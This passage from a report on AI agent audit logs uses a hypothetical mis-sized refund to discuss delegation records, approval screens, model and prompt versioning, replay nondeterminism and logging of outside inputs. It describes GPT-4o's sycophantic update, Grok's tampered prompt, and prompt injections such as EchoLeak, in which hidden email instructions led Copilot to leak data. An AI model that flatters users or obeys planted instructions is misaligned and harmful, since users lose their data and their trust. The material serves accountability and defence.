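The log should record these fields because permissions may have changed by the time a dispute arises. Suppose Maya's limit was $1,000 when she made another refund, of $300, and the shop cut the limit to $100 a week later. An investigator who looked up her current limit would wrongly conclude that she had exceeded it. If the shop has raised a limit since a refund, the investigator can miss that the refund exceeded the old one.

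An agent's permissions can change without anyone editing them. *Authorization Architectures* describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments because someone added a tool. Its record would show the same agent with much greater powers. The paper therefore recommends logging the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, as well as the final token.

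An agent can also use a permission that is out of date. Jones and colleagues treat each token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. If the shop withdrew Maya's access at 15:02, the payment agent's token might still work until 15:05. Unless the log records when the token was issued and last checked, a refund at 15:04 would look authorized or forbidden depending on which system the investigator consulted.

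The log should record the token's claims and a fingerprint of the token, but not the token itself, because anyone who stole it from the log could use it until it expired. NIST notes that people already leave credentials unprotected in logs. The fingerprint lets an investigator match the shop's entry with the authorization server's.

### What Tom approved

The payment agent had already requested 64000 cents when Tom saw "refund for order 7713". He approved the request without knowing the amount was wrong, because the screen didn't show it.

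According to *Authorization Architectures*, a prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are delegating. A more informative prompt would show the operation, the service that will carry it out, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the permission. The person could then approve once, narrow the permission, change the arguments or refuse. Tom's screen might have read "Refund $640 to the customer's card; order price $64; requested by the payment agent for Maya; the support agent read a note from the customer".

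The record should also tie the approval to the exact arguments. When the payment agent proposes the refund, the scaffold can write the tool, order, amount, currency and recipient in a fixed format and compute a fingerprint of that text. The approval record would hold this fingerprint, Tom's name, the time, an expiry and the text shown on the screen. Just before sending the call, the scaffold computes the fingerprint again from the outgoing arguments and stops if the two don't match. The format has to be strict, because "640.00" and "64000" would give different fingerprints for the same amount. It also has to leave out details that change between attempts, such as the attempt number.

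Showing the arguments and binding the approval to them prevent different mistakes:

| What goes wrong | If the screen shows the arguments | If the approval covers only those arguments, once |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is wrong before Tom sees the request | Tom can catch it | No help |
| The amount changes after Tom approves | No help | The scaffold stops the call |
| The agent uses the approval for a second refund | No help | The scaffold stops the call |

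For order 7713, binding alone would have made things worse, because the fingerprint would have matched and the log would have held strong evidence that Tom approved $640, a figure he never saw. So the record also needs the text shown on the screen. *Authorization Architectures* similarly distinguishes proving that somebody's key signed an action from proving that the person understood and intended its effect. Existing cryptography can do the first, and the paper regards the second as an open problem.

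Maya's part has the same gap. She gave the agent a goal, to "settle the complaint", and the agents worked out for themselves that a refund would achieve it. A chain of valid tokens would show that Maya had passed on her authority to issue refunds, but not that she wanted this one. Her exact words would be better evidence of that, so even a record built around authority needs some of the text that passed through the agents.

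When an agent asks for approval too often, each approval becomes weaker evidence that the person considered the action. NIST compares such agents to attackers who send login prompts until the victim taps "approve" without reading. If Tom had approved forty refunds that hour, his approval of the forty-first would prove little. Recording when the approval screen appeared and when he clicked would help a reader judge how carefully he looked, although it would also measure how fast he works.

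One answer is to approve a plan in advance, and NIST mentions that AI companies are working on such "flight plans". Nobody knows the exact arguments at that point, but the approval can set limits instead, such as no more than twenty refunds before 5 p.m., none above the price of its order. Each log entry would then identify the plan and record how much of it remained. This seems a reasonable compromise for small refunds, but a payment far outside the usual range should still get its own approval screen.

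### A published list of fields

*Authorization Architectures*, published in September 2026, reviews 89 sources and sets out what a log should hold for each tool call:

- the task, prompt or instruction behind the call
- the principals involved, the scope of their authority, its time limits and the token's claims
- the arguments, with sensitive fields removed
- the results, including information that fed into later decisions
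- the delegation chain at the time of the call
- the policy decision, with its risk score, the rule that matched and the status of any approval
- links to the data and earlier steps that led to the call

This list includes content (the prompt, arguments and results), so it is closer to Ezell and colleagues' complete record than to a bare list of approvals. The links take the most resources to record and search, according to the paper. It proposes keeping full links for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest, but doesn't settle how much to cut for privacy. The list comes from a review of other people's work, and the paper doesn't test whether investigators who have these fields reach better answers.

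The log should record the policy decision even when an action is refused. In one of the paper's invented cases, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to fetch the salary and then send the email. A control system refuses both calls because the user had granted permission only to read the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text. The record of the refusals includes the rule, the arguments and the sources, and the user can then confirm the refusal or allow the action once.

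How much the decision record can contain depends on where the check takes place. A check at the email service can record little beyond a valid token and an outside address. Only a check that follows the whole run can record that the request came from an invitation. The paper recommends using both, because an agent that bypasses the check on the run still has to pass the one at the email service. The log should record each verdict separately.

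### Agent identifiers and NIST's project

These records work only if different systems can recognize the same agent. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper, which proposed activity logs, also proposed identifiers that would let people and services know when they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. South and colleagues (2025), whom *Authorization Architectures* cites, argue that delegation to an agent should be authenticated, authorized and auditable. They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access settings that people can review. At the shop, "Maya may handle small complaints" would become a $100 limit that somebody checks before the agent uses it.

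NIST is working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments in February on questions such as:

- Should an agent's identity be fixed or last only as long as a task?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action?
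- How can a company bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves something?
- How can agents log their actions and intent in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed?

The proposed project would link each user to the agents acting for them and each action to the agent that took it, and would track where prompts and input data came from. It would build on existing standards, including OAuth, and cover agents inside companies. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage, so at first it wouldn't help an airline that receives a booking from a stranger's agent.

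*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them, the August article, and a second article on October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE accepts comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". It plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial technology. The concept paper doesn't prescribe log fields, so a company that wants them now has to choose its own.

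### Tracking people and exposing companies

Identifying everybody in a chain also makes it easier to track them. Flanagan contrasts learning that a traveler visited several airline websites with learning that they told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, stayed under a certain price and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Agents that pass on their user's intent could reveal such details, and identifiers that stay the same across services would let companies combine what each of them knows. Flanagan writes that identifying software as an agent need not identify its user.

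The objection is much stronger for a private person's agent than for Maya's. She is doing her job on her employer's systems, and the shop already knows who handled the complaint. Stripe doesn't need to know, though. Jones and colleagues tell companies to put only the minimum necessary data in a token, which may mean leaving the user anonymous or pseudonymous. The shop could give each outside service a different code for Maya and keep the key to the codes. An outside auditor would then need the shop's cooperation to identify her, which protects Maya but makes the evidence less useful if the shop is under suspicion.

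The chain could also show a supplier which agents the shop runs, what it calls them and which tasks it hands to contractors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting companies choose whether a token shows the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. The proposal is a draft by individuals and expires on December 17, 2026. A company that shows only the current actor should still keep the full chain in its own log, since the outside service won't have it.

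Authorization is harder when work crosses company boundaries. *Authorization Architectures* rates three setups against seven requirements, including whether an action can be traced to a person and whether authority narrows each time it is delegated. The two single-company setups meet several requirements at least partly. The third, a hypothetical workflow in which one company's agent hands work to another's, meets none. The two companies share no login system, permission vocabulary or log store, and neither finds out quickly when the other withdraws a permission.

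A list of ten agents would take up less than a kilobyte, so storage adds little to the cost. The expense comes from agreeing on names and formats, matching entries from clocks that differ, and making sure both companies keep their logs long enough. Few companies would bother for a $64 refund, but they might for large payments or medical records, where somebody may have to prove later which company was at fault. The IETF declined a request in July for a session on tracing agents' delegations but held one later that year in San Francisco, so a common format may eventually bring the cost down.

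### Where the chain breaks

Many systems don't pass identity on. An agent may leave out Maya's limit when it summarizes her request for the next agent, or a tool may accept one key for every caller. *Authorization Architectures* points out that the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules cover only the step between the agent's software and a tool server, and don't carry the chain of principals any further. Prasad and colleagues add that token exchange doesn't define common rules for preserving or checking a chain across several exchanges, so two systems that both follow the standard may still lose the chain between them.

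At the shop, the delegation chain would end at the refund service, because that service calls Stripe with the shop's own key. The service can link the refund to the chain by saving the claims it received next to Stripe's refund identifier. A trace identifier shared between systems would help match the entries, but it doesn't prove that anyone had permission.

If the refund service receives a request with no chain, it can refuse the request or carry it out and record the principal as unknown. Recording the account owner's name instead would be worse, because a later reader would take the guess for a fact. The shop could reasonably refuse payments without a chain and allow simple lookups. The refusals would also give its engineers a reason to fix the systems that drop the chain.

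## Which system acted: model version, system prompt and configuration

Even a complete chain of permissions would identify the payment agent only by name. The shop or its suppliers can change the agent's model, system prompt, tools or scaffold without changing that name. Somebody edited the system prompt the day before the $640 refund, so the agent that sent it may have differed from the one that handled refunds earlier in the week.

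### The parts to pin down

| Part | What to record | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Exact name sent to the provider | The shop |
| Model that answered | Name in the provider's reply | The provider |
| Settings | Values in force, including defaults | The shop, the provider or the scaffold's maker |
| System prompt | Version and fingerprint | The shop |
| Tools | Fingerprint of the list, with descriptions | The shop or whoever runs the tools |
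| Scaffold | Release or build number | The shop or the scaffold's maker |
| Skills and memory files | Fingerprint of each file loaded | The shop, or the agent itself |
| Safety filters and fallback | Refusals, and each switch to another model | The provider |

Skills are files of instructions that a scaffold loads when a task needs them, and memory files hold notes from earlier sessions. An agent can often write to its own memory, so its behavior may change without a person editing anything.

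The log has to record the configuration for each model call, because it can change during a session. Since autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers have been able to replace an agent's tools in an open session and change how much a model reasons mid-conversation.

An activity log should record default settings as well as the ones a user chose, because the defaults can change. The Decoder reports that on March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from "high" to "medium" because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. A log of only the settings a user had chosen would not show either change.

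Scaffolds often insert the date, the user's name or stored memories into the system prompt, so the prompt's fingerprint changes at nearly every call. Fingerprinting the template separately from the finished text avoids this. A single fingerprint for the whole configuration shows that something changed but not what. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends recording a configuration fingerprint with every step, along with the versions of the scaffold, the model and the log format.

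OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a field for the agent's version, which can be a number, such as 1.0.0, or a date. The company still needs its own list of which prompt, tools and scaffold made up each version.

### Names that point to different models

Providers offer aliases, names that they can later point to a different model. OpenAI introduced one called "chat-latest" on May 28, 2026 and moved it to a newer model on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A reader who finds "chat-latest" in a log therefore also needs the date and OpenAI's list of changes to identify the model.

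It can be hard to tell an alias from a fixed name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. Anthropic changed its naming system between the two.

The date when an alias switched to a new model version can also be unclear. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, so the release date alone didn't show which model answered during that week. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when "gpt-4o" had started pointing to its current version, and a reply listed what each alias pointed to.

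The log should record the requested and served model names in separate fields. The requested name shows how the shop set up its agent, and the served name shows what ran. OpenTelemetry requires the requested name whenever it is available but only recommends the served one, so a shop should check that its software records both. The served name is more useful in an investigation.

A model's behavior can change even when its name doesn't. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training) constant for each model name, but it can change the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally produces small differences. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, without changing the models' names. A shop whose agent judges photos of damaged goods might have got different answers on September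 24 and 26, though its log would show the same model on both days. The time of each call therefore helps identify which system acted.

### When another model answers

Several of Anthropic's models have safety classifiers, filters that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can set the service to pass a declined request to another model automatically. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, the point where the service switched models, and a list of every attempt.

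When a reply arrives in pieces, the first piece names the model. If a filter stops that model halfway, another continues from the partial text, and a log that takes the model name only from the first piece will wrongly attribute the whole reply to the first model.

For about an hour after a fallback, the service also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those replies have no handoff marker because no model declined the requests, so they can be identified from the served model's name but not from markers alone.

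Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, stores both the requested and served model names and counts the requests each fallback model served. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that without a fallback, a refused task usually scores zero, the same as a task the model attempted and got wrong. The refund log could have the same ambiguity. If something in the customer's note triggered a filter, a less capable model might have handled the rest of the complaint, and only the served name would show this.

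Consumer products can switch models too. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the product might change models from one message to the next when a conversation became sensitive, and that it would tell users which model was active if they asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users who didn't ask at the time would have had to rely on whatever the product recorded.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

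OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had already released five major updates under the name GPT-4o since May 2024. Within a few days, the name covered several different systems:

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT ran as GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier version |
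| April 24–25 | The update, as it gradually replaced the earlier version |
| April 26 to late April 27 | The update |
| From late April 27 | The update, with an edited system prompt to reduce the problem |
| From April 28, for about 24 hours | The earlier version, as it gradually replaced the update |

A user with a saved conversation from April 25 couldn't tell from the model's name and the date which version had written it. If the log recorded the model version and prompt version for each reply, someone could compare conversations under the old and new models to measure the effect of the update. They could also compare the new model's conversations before and after the prompt edit to test OpenAI's statement that the edit mitigated much of the harm.

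Version records also make a rollback possible, because a company can only return to an earlier version if it has kept that version and knows which one it is. The records don't show why a version behaves badly. OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. Separating their effects would require training records, which only the model's developer has.

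OpenAI also acknowledged that its release notes contained too little information about the update. It hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Grok in May and July 2025

In xAI's case, the cause was a prompt change, not the model itself. According to a company statement that VentureBeat published in full, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, bypassing xAI's review process for such changes. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

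A log that recorded only the model's name would have shown nothing unusual that night. If the log had also recorded a fingerprint of the prompt with every reply, the fingerprint would have changed when the prompt was edited, and xAI could have listed every affected reply without reading any of them. The new fingerprint would not have matched any approved version, so a scaffold that checked it before each call could have refused to run.

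xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks on prompt changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't say who had made the edit, or publish the exact text in its statement.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a July 7 update to an "upstream code path" had changed the bot's behavior. According to xAI's account, which Willison also reproduces, engineers ran ablations (tests that remove or change one part at a time) to find the instructions responsible. They identified three lines, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

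Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that that line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A collection of approved prompts therefore doesn't prove what ran, so the scaffold should compute the fingerprint from the text it sends, when it sends it.

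### The edited prompt behind the refund

Suppose the previous day's edit was to the payment agent's prompt, and the log holds a prompt version for every refund. An investigator could then count refunds larger than the price of the order:

| Payment agent's prompt | Refunds | Larger than the order's price |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7, in use for the previous month | 1,200 | 0 |
| Version 8, since the edit | 90 | 3 |

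If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all three errors falling among the 90 newer refunds would be about 1 in 3,000. If order 7713 were the only error, the chance of it falling there would be about 1 in 14, which is weak evidence. Either way, something else may have changed at the same time. The investigator can use the model name, tool fingerprint and scaffold version to check whether version 8 was the only difference.

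Each call's log entry needs the prompt version, even if the log also records when the prompt was edited. A copy of the agent that started before the edit may keep the old prompt until somebody restarts it, so both versions can be running at the same time.

The agent's log doesn't need to explain the edit, because a version-control system, which programmers use to track changes to code, can hold both prompts, the editor's name, the time, the reason and the reviewer's approval. The version number links the refund to that history. The shop should test version 8 if it changed how the agent writes amounts, but if it only changed how the agent greets people, the investigator would probably look elsewhere first.

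### Why a replay may not repeat the mistake

One test is to rerun the payment agent with each prompt and see whether it asks for $640. A single run with each is weak evidence, because models usually choose each token partly at random.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary by having six models each attempt 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly. When the request was ambiguous, as "settle the complaint" arguably is, the score for arguments fell to 0.52.

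Yagubyan also found that agents whose tool order varied tended to fail more often, but that differences in arguments didn't predict failure. Most of those differences were harmless, such as alternative wordings of a search. But some would matter to the shop, such as $640 in place of $64.

An agent's results still vary between identical runs at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of agents built on three openly available models, with each of twelve setups attempting 500 programming problems ten times. Within a setup, the success rates of the best and worst attempts differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the differences didn't shrink at temperature 0. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different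 strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in every one of five attempts.

Some models repeat their actions more consistently than others. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a test of 20 questions, each run five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 70B took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same sequence every time a question was repeated.

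The remaining variation comes largely from how providers run their models. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) can give 0 because the computer rounds −10²⁰ + 1 to −10²⁰. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes requests from many customers in batches, and that the batch size affects the order of the additions. The reply to Maya's request could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service.

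Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the problem to this cause and offered a fix. According to a forum summary of the paper, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies with standard software. With the fix, they all produced the same reply, but more slowly. A company that runs its own model can use software like this, but one that rents a model has to take whatever the provider uses.

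Replies can also depend on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the type or number of processors can significantly change replies, especially from reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on a token's probability is negligible when the model is nearly certain, and significant when the probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8. A replay would therefore probably show the payment agent's extra zero if the agent was almost certain to write it, but the result might depend on the hardware if the probability was in that middle range.

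The recorded settings may not be the ones the model used. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Gemini 3 Pro, accessed through one service, barely varied its behavior at a temperature of 0.7 until the researchers also changed a second setting. Some newer models offer less control. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature.

The model may have been shut down by the time of a dispute. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that it would shut down two older ChatGPT models on August 10. A customer who complained six months after one of those models acted would have been too late for the action to be replayed on it.

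The outside world changes as well. The order now has a refund, and the shop can't send $640 again as an experiment. To rerun the agent, the shop would have to replace Stripe with a simulator and give the agent the tool results from the original run, which requires a log that kept them in full. Even then, the log won't contain a result for any call the agent didn't make the first time.

Replay is therefore better at estimating how often something happens than at reproducing a particular run. If version 7 requests the right amount in all 50 runs and version 8 gets it wrong in 20 of 50, the edit is the likely cause. If neither version makes a mistake in 50 runs, the shop can rule out only error rates above about 6%. This follows from the rule of thumb that zero errors in *n* runs means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about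 3,000 error-free runs.

### What providers don't disclose

Many companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, because the prompts contain product decisions that a competitor could copy and may reveal weaknesses to an attacker. In May 2025, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to have published theirs. A shop that buys a finished agent may never see its system prompt.

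Model providers also make changes that customers can't see. Anthropic doesn't publish which model its automatic fallback will choose for each requested model and type of refusal, though it does identify the model that answered. Customers can't log a change to the request router or a classifier if the provider doesn't tell them about it.

The shop can at least save what the provider sends. The most useful items are the name of the model served, the time, any refusal or handoff, and the identifier of each reply, which the provider may be able to match to its own records. The shop would have to ask quickly, since OpenAI, for example, keeps API data for 30 days by default, according to Darinor.

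A shop can also look for undisclosed changes by giving its agent the same test cases every day. This works only for large changes, because ordinary variation can hide a drop of two or three points. The Claude Code episode shows how hard such changes are to detect. Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes, including the lower reasoning effort and a line in the system prompt asking for shorter replies. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public and that its tests were too narrow to catch a 3% drop in quality.

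One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and showed that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in that analysis. But the analysis shows that a customer with full session records can detect a change the provider hasn't announced, even if only the provider can say what caused it.

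### A fingerprint in the log and the text with the developer

A developer can keep an agent's prompt private and still be held accountable for it. The deployer's log records the prompt's version number and fingerprint at every call, and the developer keeps the text. If something goes wrong, the developer shows the text to an investigator, who computes its fingerprint and checks that it matches the one in the log.

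A version number is easy to read and shows the order of changes, but a developer could change the prompt and still call it "version 8". A fingerprint would reveal this. If the developer edited the prompt after an incident, the new text wouldn't match the logged fingerprint.

The arrangement depends on who computes the fingerprint. If the shop's own scaffold sends the prompt, the shop can compute it. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the shop has to trust the value it receives, though a developer who reports false values from the start risks an investigator comparing them with its internal records.

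The developer also has to keep every version for at least as long as its customers keep their logs. Contracts would need to cover this, who may read the text, and how quickly the developer must produce it. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was phasing out reusable prompt objects, a feature that let developers store prompts on its platform. A company that used them as its archive would need to copy the old versions elsewhere.

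A competitor with a leaked prompt could use the fingerprint to confirm that the copy was real, unless the developer had included a secret value when computing the fingerprint and shared that value only with the investigator.

The same approach works for tool descriptions, skills and scaffold code. It works less well for a rented model, because customers can't inspect the weights and the provider is unlikely to give them to an investigator. A small company can expect, at most, fixed model names, a public record of changes and advance notice of shutdowns.

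## What the agent read: retrieved content and other outside inputs

An agent can treat two complaints differently even when its model, prompt and settings stay the same, because it reads different text for each one. Much of that text comes from people outside the company, a few of whom may want the agent to misbehave.

### Where outside text comes from

| Input | Who can write or change it | Why its name or address may not be enough later |
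|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and visitors if the site takes comments | The page may change or disappear |
| Email or customer's note | Anyone who can write to the shop | Staff may delete it |
| File | Anyone with permission to edit it | Later edits replace the text, unless the system keeps versions |
| Database row | Staff and other programs | The refund itself changes the row for order 7713 |
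| Search results | The search service, and the owners of the pages it lists | Results vary with the user, the place and the time |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool | The text can change while the tool keeps its name |
| Message from another agent | The other agent, and whoever wrote what that agent read | It may exist nowhere else |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, in earlier sessions | The agent can overwrite it, and it may not identify its original source |

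Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. Ezell and colleagues warn that an apparently innocent tool's description can contain instructions for the agent to send the user's data to an attacker. Memory is also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* describes a memory tool whose files persist between conversations, so text that an outsider planted in March could influence an agent in June.

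Even with content capture on, a log may hold little of what the agent read. When an agent searches a company's documents, OpenTelemetry omits the query and the list of retrieved documents by default. If someone opts in, it specifies only an identifier and relevance score for each document.

### A planted instruction or an ordinary mistake

The customer's note is the best evidence of whether the agents handling order 7713 obeyed a planted instruction or made a mistake, and its exact wording matters:

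| What the note tells the agent to do | Likely source of the email | Likely source of the $640 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $640 and copy the invoice to an outside address | The note | The note |
| Copy the invoice to an outside address | The note | Something else, such as the edited prompt |
| Add a discount code to the account, which neither agent did | Something else | Something else |

An investigator who knew only that the note contained a planted instruction would probably blame that instruction for everything. In the second case, the shop would then start screening notes but keep using a faulty prompt.

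An investigator may need only one suspicious sentence to find a planted instruction, but to rule one out and conclude that the agent simply made a mistake, they have to check everything it read, including tool descriptions and memory. Investigators therefore often need the log to include outside inputs, even when nobody attacked the agent.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and leak the data without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers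 in May, and that Microsoft and Aim made it public on June 11. Microsoft reported no sign that anybody had used it against customers.

The official public record is very short. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's list of vulnerabilities, has a one-sentence description and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US vulnerability database scored the same flaw 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim's researchers published much more, including which safeguards their email had got past. But they were attacking from outside, so they could see Copilot's replies but not everything it had received.

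Ezell and colleagues used the public information to describe the three kinds of cause in their framework, but each description had a gap. The scaffold failed to catch the malicious email or the harmful reply, but its design isn't public. An attacker could place a request in an inbox that Copilot read, but outsiders knew little about which emails would work. It's also unclear whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or recognized them and complied anyway.

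To find the cause, they write, investigators would need:

- activity logs that show the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs
- reasoning traces that show how the model interpreted the instructions and how much priority it gave them
- documentation and change logs for Copilot's defenses against prompt injection, including the fix

Investigators could use the same records to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate and how much risk remained.

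Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so the user couldn't trace what had happened. The log therefore has to get its list of sources from the scaffold, not from the agent's reply.

Microsoft now documents such a list. Copilot's audit log identifies each file or email that Copilot used and records the action Copilot took, any sensitivity label on the item, and whether a filter detected a prompt injection in it. An investigator could use the identifier to find a suspicious email if the mailbox still held it. The detection field would probably not have helped with EchoLeak, because the email got past Microsoft's filter and so the log would have shown no injection.

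ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the customer's own browser and network monitoring could therefore have missed it. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, since patched, that also relied partly on prompt injection.

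### Addresses, identifiers and copies

The content at a web address can change within minutes. An attacker can remove a planted instruction as soon as an agent has read it, or show it only to agents. An investigator who opened the address a week later would find a harmless page and might conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to an archived copy of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. This also works for some other web pages, but an archive may have no copy from that day, or may have saved a different version from the one the agent saw.

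Search results are harder to recover because the same query can return different pages for two customers. Developers using the search service described in Anthropic's *Web search tool* can supply the user's city, region, country and time zone to get local results. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep a description of whatever a tool had available for personalization, such as the user's location and history. The log therefore needs to record the query, the location sent with it, the time, and the results in order.

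Unless a source keeps numbered versions, the shop needs its own copy of what the agent received.

### What the scaffold fetched and what the model saw

An exact copy of a web page can mislead an investigator if the model read only part of it. Scaffolds often shorten pages, and some pass them to another model before the agent sees them.

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how Anthropic's coding agent handled web pages in October 2025. The scaffold fetched up to about 10 MB, converted the page to plain text with simple formatting, and cut the text to 100 KB. A small, fast model then read the text and the main agent's question and wrote a concise answer, with no quotation longer than 125 characters. The main agent worked from that answer. The scaffold also cached each page for 15 minutes, so a second fetch within that time could return the earlier copy even if the site had changed.

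Suppose an agent that works this way reads a page with 180 KB of text. An instruction 150 KB into the page would reach neither model, but a log of the whole page would include it, and an investigator might blame it. An instruction 20 KB in would reach the small model and could distort its answer without appearing in it. A log of only what the main agent read would then contain the misleading answer but not the cause.

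The log should therefore hold both the page as the scaffold fetched it and the exact text that entered each model's context. It should also record how the text changed in between, such as where the scaffold cut it and which model summarized it. Strands Agents, an agent framework, cuts pages to 50,000 characters by default and adds a visible marker, so a reader can at least see that text is missing.

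The shop may not be able to read some of the text itself. Anthropic's search service gives the developer each result's address, title and date, but encrypts the page's text. The developer can save the encrypted text and send it back, and Anthropic's servers will decrypt it for the model, so the shop could continue the conversation from that point. Replies based on a search also include citations, each with up to 150 characters of the source in readable form.

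Since February 2026, Claude has also been able to write code during a search to filter the results, as Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) explains. Claude then reads the code's output. Developers can leave the raw results out of the reply they receive, which saves space but removes the list of what the code discarded. An investigator would want the code, its output and that list, because a bug in the code could remove the one page that contradicted the others.

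### Long runs and compressed context

When a run gets long, the scaffold or the provider may remove old text from the context or replace it with a summary, which providers call compaction.

The forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* reproduces a passage of OpenAI's documentation that describes one version of this. The service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results with a single encrypted item. OpenAI calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If this happened while an agent was working on order 7713, Maya's request would be kept, but the customer's note, which arrived as a tool result, would be inside the encrypted item, so nobody at the shop could tell whether the planted instruction had survived.

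Anthropic's developer software can instead make the summary on the shop's side, where the shop can save and read it. In an example in Anthropic's *Context editing*, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. Under the instructions for writing it, the summary should include the user's preferences and any promises made to the user. A planted instruction disguised as the customer's preference could end up there with no indication that it came from the note.

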